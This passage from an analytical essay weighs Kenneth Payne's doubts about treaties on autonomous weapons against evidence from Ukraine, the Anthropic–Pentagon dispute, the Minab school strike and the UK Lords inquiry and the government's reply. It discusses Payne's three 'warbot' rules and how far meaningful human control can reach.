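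A later experiment was more reassuring. *Algorithmic Stability* describes games that CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other had to guess. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups' first responses, and most players in each group combined military measures with diplomacy or other kinds of pressure.

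This is weak evidence against the idea that uncertainty about a rival's AI directly leads people to escalate, because an experiment with 29 players could have detected only a large effect. The uncertain group also wanted more information about the rival's AI, and CSIS judged that such gaps in information do make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

### Useful weapons, defences and shared losses

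One reply to Payne is that states have often accepted limits on weapons they found useful, such as nuclear weapons. Payne granted in 2018 that monitoring and restrictions on nuclear development and testing had helped to stabilise the balance between the superpowers, though he attributed this to the very large industrial plant involved. So military value does not rule out a treaty, as long as states can see enough of what their rivals are doing.

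A ban is harder to keep in wartime, as the collapse of the limits on submarine warfare showed. In the 2024 Carnegie Council interview, Scharre said that the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The submarines were already in service and needed only new orders, much as armed drones would need only new software to become autonomous.

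James Black of RAND Europe told the Lords that if Britain decided using swarms of drones was unethical, it would need to invest heavily in ways of stopping other people's swarms. Payne tends to assume that a state has to match whatever its rival builds, but on Black's view it may be enough to make the rival's weapon less useful. In the numerical example, a good defence might bring the prize for cheating back down from 10 to 5, making the inspectors' job easier again.

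But a defence against a thousand drones would probably have to be autonomous too, since no crew could approve a thousand shots in time. A full ban would hinder such a defence, but a two-tier treaty need not if it allowed machines to shoot at other machines under human supervision, as they already do on warships. Black's reply is therefore a better argument for the two-tier approach than for a full ban. However, he was discussing what Britain should do if others showed less restraint, not a treaty. The defence also might not work, and a government that doubted it would still be tempted to build its own swarm.

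Campaigners argue more broadly that an arms race benefits nobody. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". The history of poison gas offers some support for their fears. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Germany developed gas in the First World War partly because it feared that France was working on it too. Gas increased the suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

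He also fears that states in a hurry will skip safety tests, and gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure from a funding deadline, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Competition with a rival power might well put developers under more pressure than the funding deadline did.

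Payne could accept all of this, because the campaigners' point shows that a treaty would be worth having, but not that states would keep it. The point does give governments a reason to fund better verification, and rivals have sometimes acted on a shared interest of this kind. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that during the Cold War the United States gave its competitors the technology that prevents unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have threatened Americans too.

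### Ukraine and the Pentagon

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether competition pushes armies towards autonomy. Scharre, who had recently been there, said in 2024 that jamming was driving the shift, because a drone that can finish its attack alone when the enemy cuts the radio link is much more useful than one that cannot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones able to navigate by themselves hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for those that needed constant manual control.

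Payne's argument predicts an improvement on that scale, and it is hard to imagine either army giving it up in the middle of a war. But in the usual version of this attack, a person picks the target while the link still works, and the drone flies only the last stretch alone. The Ukrainian army has therefore gained a great deal from a kind of autonomy that a ban on autonomous weapons could allow. It is less clear how much more it would gain by letting the drone choose the target, and that extra gain is the incentive that matters for a treaty. Both armies have also got round jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control to the end.

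Events in Washington fit Payne's view better. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, does not forbid autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

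A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September 2026, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

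The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of using autonomous weapons, and that it will punish a company that tries to take that option away. This is some evidence for Payne, since a military that expected little from autonomous weapons would have had less reason to fight over them. But the Pentagon also refused the limit on surveillance, so it may have cared more about who makes the rules than about autonomous weapons. And a promise to Anthropic would have bound only American forces, so the refusal is weak evidence of whether the United States would accept a limit that also bound Russia and China.

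## What Payne proposes in place of a treaty

Payne told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that AI in combat was inevitable, so people would have to think about "making it as good as we can". He wanted democracies to set their own norms for military AI, hold their own machines to them, and test each system as thoroughly as possible. He also wanted each system to be able to give "a coherent account of why it acted the way it did" and to check back with people to make sure it was still doing what they wanted.

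A government could do all this without anyone else's agreement, and it could keep building the weapons. In his 2017 article, Payne expected that defending against intelligent machines would take more AI, and on that view a country that abstained would be vulnerable.

He also saw a role for Britain abroad, telling the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that Britain would be "a key signaller of norms" on autonomous weapons. James Black of RAND Europe suggested a model from space policy. Britain had renounced destructive anti-satellite missiles while investing in other military uses of space, and had led a push at the UN for agreed standards. Black thought this worked because Britain had enough capability to be credible but was not a superpower defending its own dominance.

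When the Lords asked Payne for one recommendation to the government, he gave two. He wanted Britain to have a second way of delivering nuclear weapons, because AI might affect the safety of its missile submarines. He also wanted a "democratically selected public commission" on military AI, like the one that discussed abortion in Ireland. In the Irish assembly, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair heard evidence over several months and voted on recommendations, and a referendum followed in 2018. Payne did not tell the Lords whether his commission would see secret information or whether ministers would have to follow its advice.

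### Three rules for a warbot

Payne ends *I, Warbot* with three rules for military robots, adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots may not injure a human being, a rule that would not work for a machine built to kill. An endorsement on the publisher Hurst's page for *I, Warbot* describes the new rules as Payne's alternative to a ban. Salisbury (2021) quotes all three in *Warbots*, a review of the book.

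Under the first rule, a warbot should "only kill those I want it to", and as humanely as possible. To obey, it would have to tell its targets from everyone else, even when the enemy is trying to fool it. But the rule refers to the commander's wishes, not the law, so a commander could use a warbot to massacre a village without it breaking the rule.

The second rule is that a warbot should understand its commander's intentions and "work creatively to achieve them". An officer who tells a subordinate to stop some tanks crossing a river may not need to add that the army wants the bridge intact tomorrow. Armies call this mission command. The commander sets the aim and leaves the method to someone on the spot with the same training. Payne said in 2021 that the usual risks of delegation are "on steroids" with AI, because a commander cannot easily imagine how a machine will respond. The situation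 may also change after the machine has left, changing what the commander wants. Having the machine check back would help, but each check takes time and needs a working radio link. Salisbury notes that Payne acknowledges a tension between efficiency and creativity.

Under the third rule, a warbot should protect the people on its own side and sacrifice itself for them, "but not at the expense of the mission". Someone would have to specify how many soldiers' lives an objective is worth. The rule can also conflict with the first. If a hidden gunman opens fire on a patrol, the warbot may be able to save the patrol only by killing a person its commander has never identified. A human escort would shoot back under standing rules of engagement. A programmer would have to write similar rules for the warbot, and Payne's three rules would soon need many exceptions.

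The reviewer for the Morning Star, a British newspaper, found the rules "far from reassuring". That criticism is fair if the rules are meant to protect civilians, whom they do not mention. They make more sense as a list of what an army should demand from its suppliers. Payne has given up on arms control, so it is unsurprising that any army could adopt his rules without consulting its enemies.

### The "last trench-line"

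Payne described meaningful human control to the Lords as "the last trench-line" in a long retreat. By his account, people first wanted to approve each attack, then settled for watching with the power to stop it, and then for a phrase that guarantees neither, with technology driving each step. He dated the phrase to the previous year and a half, but it was not that new, as the British campaign group Article 36 was already using it in 2013. He is right, though, that the phrase is vague enough to allow much weaker human control.

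Payne's clearest case for human control was the launch of nuclear weapons. The consequences of the decision are vast, and he estimated that an intercontinental missile is in flight for about 20 minutes, which leaves some time for judgement. He put Phalanx, the automatic gun that defends a ship at close range, at the other extreme. An anti-ship missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers three kilometres in about ten seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each burst of fire would often be too late. Payne could see no meaningful human control in such a case.

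But the ship's captain still decides when to switch the gun on, and can leave it off when friendly aircraft are nearby. The captain therefore controls the conditions in which the gun fires, if not each shot. This works fairly well because the gun has a short range and shoots at a narrow class of targets. Black made a similar point about landmines. A mine cannot move and detects only whether something has stood on it, so people are broadly content with it in certain limited situations. Speed therefore matters, but so does how much can go wrong between the last human decision and the explosion.

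Payne thought the hard cases lay in the "huge swathe of territory" between nuclear launch and Phalanx. A commander might, for example, send a swarm of drones against a column of tanks near a town. The commander may have an hour to decide whether to launch, but by the time the drones choose their targets, the column may have driven into the town. The drones choose in seconds, so nobody can approve each strike. The commander could limit where and how long the swarm operated, and recall it if the radio link held, but competent officers would disagree about whether that was enough. Payne added that anyone who used such weapons for more than close-in defence would have to accept a risk to justice. A company or government might take the blame for a machine's war crime, but he did not see how anyone could provide restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm to victims.

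Lord Clement-Jones asked whether there could ever be a "ready reckoner" showing where human control was appropriate. Payne was sceptical, because "you reserve the right to change your mind in conflict". A government may think differently when it is losing than it did "in the calm of Westminster". But every law of war is a promise made in calmer times, and governments have kept many of them under pressure. If Payne's objection rules out a table of permitted uses, it also counts against the national norms he favours. A better reason for scepticism is that new weapons, such as swarms, would keep appearing that the table didn't cover, though a government could revise it.

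### The school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

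Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported these remarks in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

If a person did approve the strike, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military operations, not autonomy itself. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so no officer had to decide that fast, but the pace must have limited how long anyone could spend on a doubtful target.

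The value of human approval depends on which of the reported causes was correct. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer reading the same file would have had the same outdated information and might have made the same mistake without AI. Payne's demand for a coherent account could have helped, provided that the account included the age of the evidence. If people ignored warnings, the information was available and the failure was human. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias, a risk that Payne told the Lords training could reduce. This cause would be the most damaging to his proposals, because human approval provides no real control if the person always says yes. Like Payne's F-35 pilot, the person approving needs some way of knowing what the software has left out.

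### Testing machines against soldiers

Keith Dear, who wanted to compare machines with soldiers in tests, thought the law of war could already govern autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Dear said one could test a machine's ability to meet each principle. After a mistake, investigators would ask the commander much the same questions as they would about a soldier who went rogue, including whether the commander had checked the system's training data and understood its orders. He thought a bereaved parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for *not* handing a decision to a machine.

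Testing suits the first principle better than the second. An examiner can show a machine 10,000 pictures of tanks and ambulances and count its errors, but there is no set of correct answers for how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. Payne saw a conflict in the law between the right to life and the weighing of deaths. A human officer can apply the law without settling that conflict, but a programmer has to write some answer into the code. This is why Payne doubted that anyone could "capture a British ethics of warfare and upload it". According to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*, other witnesses went further and said that AI would probably never be able to judge whether an attack was proportionate.

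Black noticed that this has both a drawback and a benefit. Armies have long tolerated grey areas because nobody can know what a soldier is thinking, and software forces them to make more precise choices. That is uncomfortable, but a lawyer could read the choice and object to it before anyone died.

Payne's other reply was that machines will do things no soldier does. There is "no human equivalent of a 10,000-strong aerial swarm", so it is unclear what the human baseline would be. In a hypothetical case, soldiers who make 100 attacks with a 5% error rate hit five wrong targets, while a swarm that makes 10,000 attacks with a 1% error rate hits 100. The swarm easily passes Dear's test but does twenty times as much accidental harm. Dear could rightly answer that a commander must also judge whether the whole operation is proportionate, but then comparing error rates is no longer enough to decide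 whether using the swarm is acceptable.

One objection to Dear comes from a lawyer, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international law governs human decisions and does not adequately cover killing by machines. His main example is a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Existing law can still apply here, because someone chose the area and was responsible for checking who else was in it. It is harder to apply when a system that adapts to its surroundings does something that nobody intended and no test revealed. Dear's audit might then find that everyone had followed the procedure and that no one was to blame.

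### The Lords report and the government's reply

The Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023, and UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) summarises its main proposals. The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts towards an international instrument banning systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but left open whether this should be a treaty. It also asked the government to seek a ban on AI in nuclear command, adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and ensure human control at every stage from design to use. *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a comment from the British campaign group Drone Wars, notes that the committee's members came from the core of the political and security establishment. The members had heard Payne's doubts and still thought an agreement worth pursuing.

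In February 2024, Rishi Sunak's government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because campaigners tended to treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban (*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, UK Government, 2024). Ministers called this a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. They expected adversaries to use legal instruments to hold back responsible countries while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. The government's policy reflected Payne's fear of cheating, at least in substance.

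The ministers otherwise mostly sided with Dear. They said existing humanitarian law was enough, and promised rigorous testing and new legal reviews when an update materially changed a weapon. The committee had also asked them to compare autonomous weapons with human-operated ones. They agreed to study where AI could outperform people, but gave priority to making people and machines work well together. On nuclear weapons they promised to keep "human political control", which is a weaker commitment than keeping AI out of the command system.

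For everything else the standard was "context-appropriate human involvement". A fast air-defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. This resembles Payne's range of cases, and like Payne the ministers declined to draw lines along it. But this gives Britain a weak norm to signal, because nobody outside the Ministry of Defence can tell when human involvement has stopped being appropriate to the context. By contrast, other countries can see whether a state that renounces destructive anti-satellite missiles has kept its word.

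The ministry also responded unfavourably to Payne's proposal for a public commission. It said that it did not generally consult the public at large, and pointed to its ethics panel and to events with experts and civil society. In the Lords debate on the report (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*), Holmes called for public engagement modelled on the Warnock commission, which had helped make IVF acceptable in Britain.

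Military AI is still a priority for the present British government. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, wrote in October that the government had strengthened its commitment to it in recent weeks. Britain did not join that month's call for treaty negotiations, but in September it had accepted the UN definition based on what a system can do. Ministers had objected to that kind of definition in 2024.

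### Why rivalry would spare a national norm

If fear of a rival would make Britain cheat on a treaty, the same fear should make it drop a norm that its rivals never promised to keep. Payne partly concedes this, admitting that ruthless competitors might push democracies towards looser rules. He also said in 2021 that democracies' norms might change as a result of the AI itself.

Payne's best answer, though he never presents it as one, is that much of what he asks for makes a weapon more useful. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes its warhead, and one that doesn't do what its commander intended may lose the battle. An army therefore has its own reasons to test its machines and make sure they follow orders, whatever the enemy does. In terms of the earlier numerical example, a state gains nothing by breaking a promise to own weapons that work.

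This answer fails when control slows an army down. If an enemy's drones strike without waiting for approval, they may destroy drones that have to wait. Testing also takes time, and Payne said in 2021 that an army whose code gives it an edge cannot spend decades refining it. Since nobody can impose the same delays on both armies, only the careful side would be delayed. This is an argument for the kind of mutual agreement that Payne thinks will not happen.

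Payne's "ray of sunshine" in 2021 was that democracies led in AI. A country that is well ahead can accept a slower, more careful weapon and still win. But a government that shared his view that a small, hidden lead could be decisive would never feel safe enough to be careful. The lead is also mostly American. Payne told the Lords that Britain was a second-tier power and that the gap would widen, and he had warned in 2021 that countries importing such weapons would be buying "a black box". Britain could hardly impose its own norms on software it could not inspect. This may be one reason why he wanted Britain to consider building a large AI model of its own.

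Domestic opinion might partly replace a treaty partner in holding a government to its rules. A government that broke rules written by a citizens' commission could lose votes at the next election. But voters can punish only what they find out about, and they are no better able than foreign inspectors to see what a weapon's code permits. The American public, for example, was still waiting for the Pentagon's findings on Minab almost nine months after the war with Iran began.
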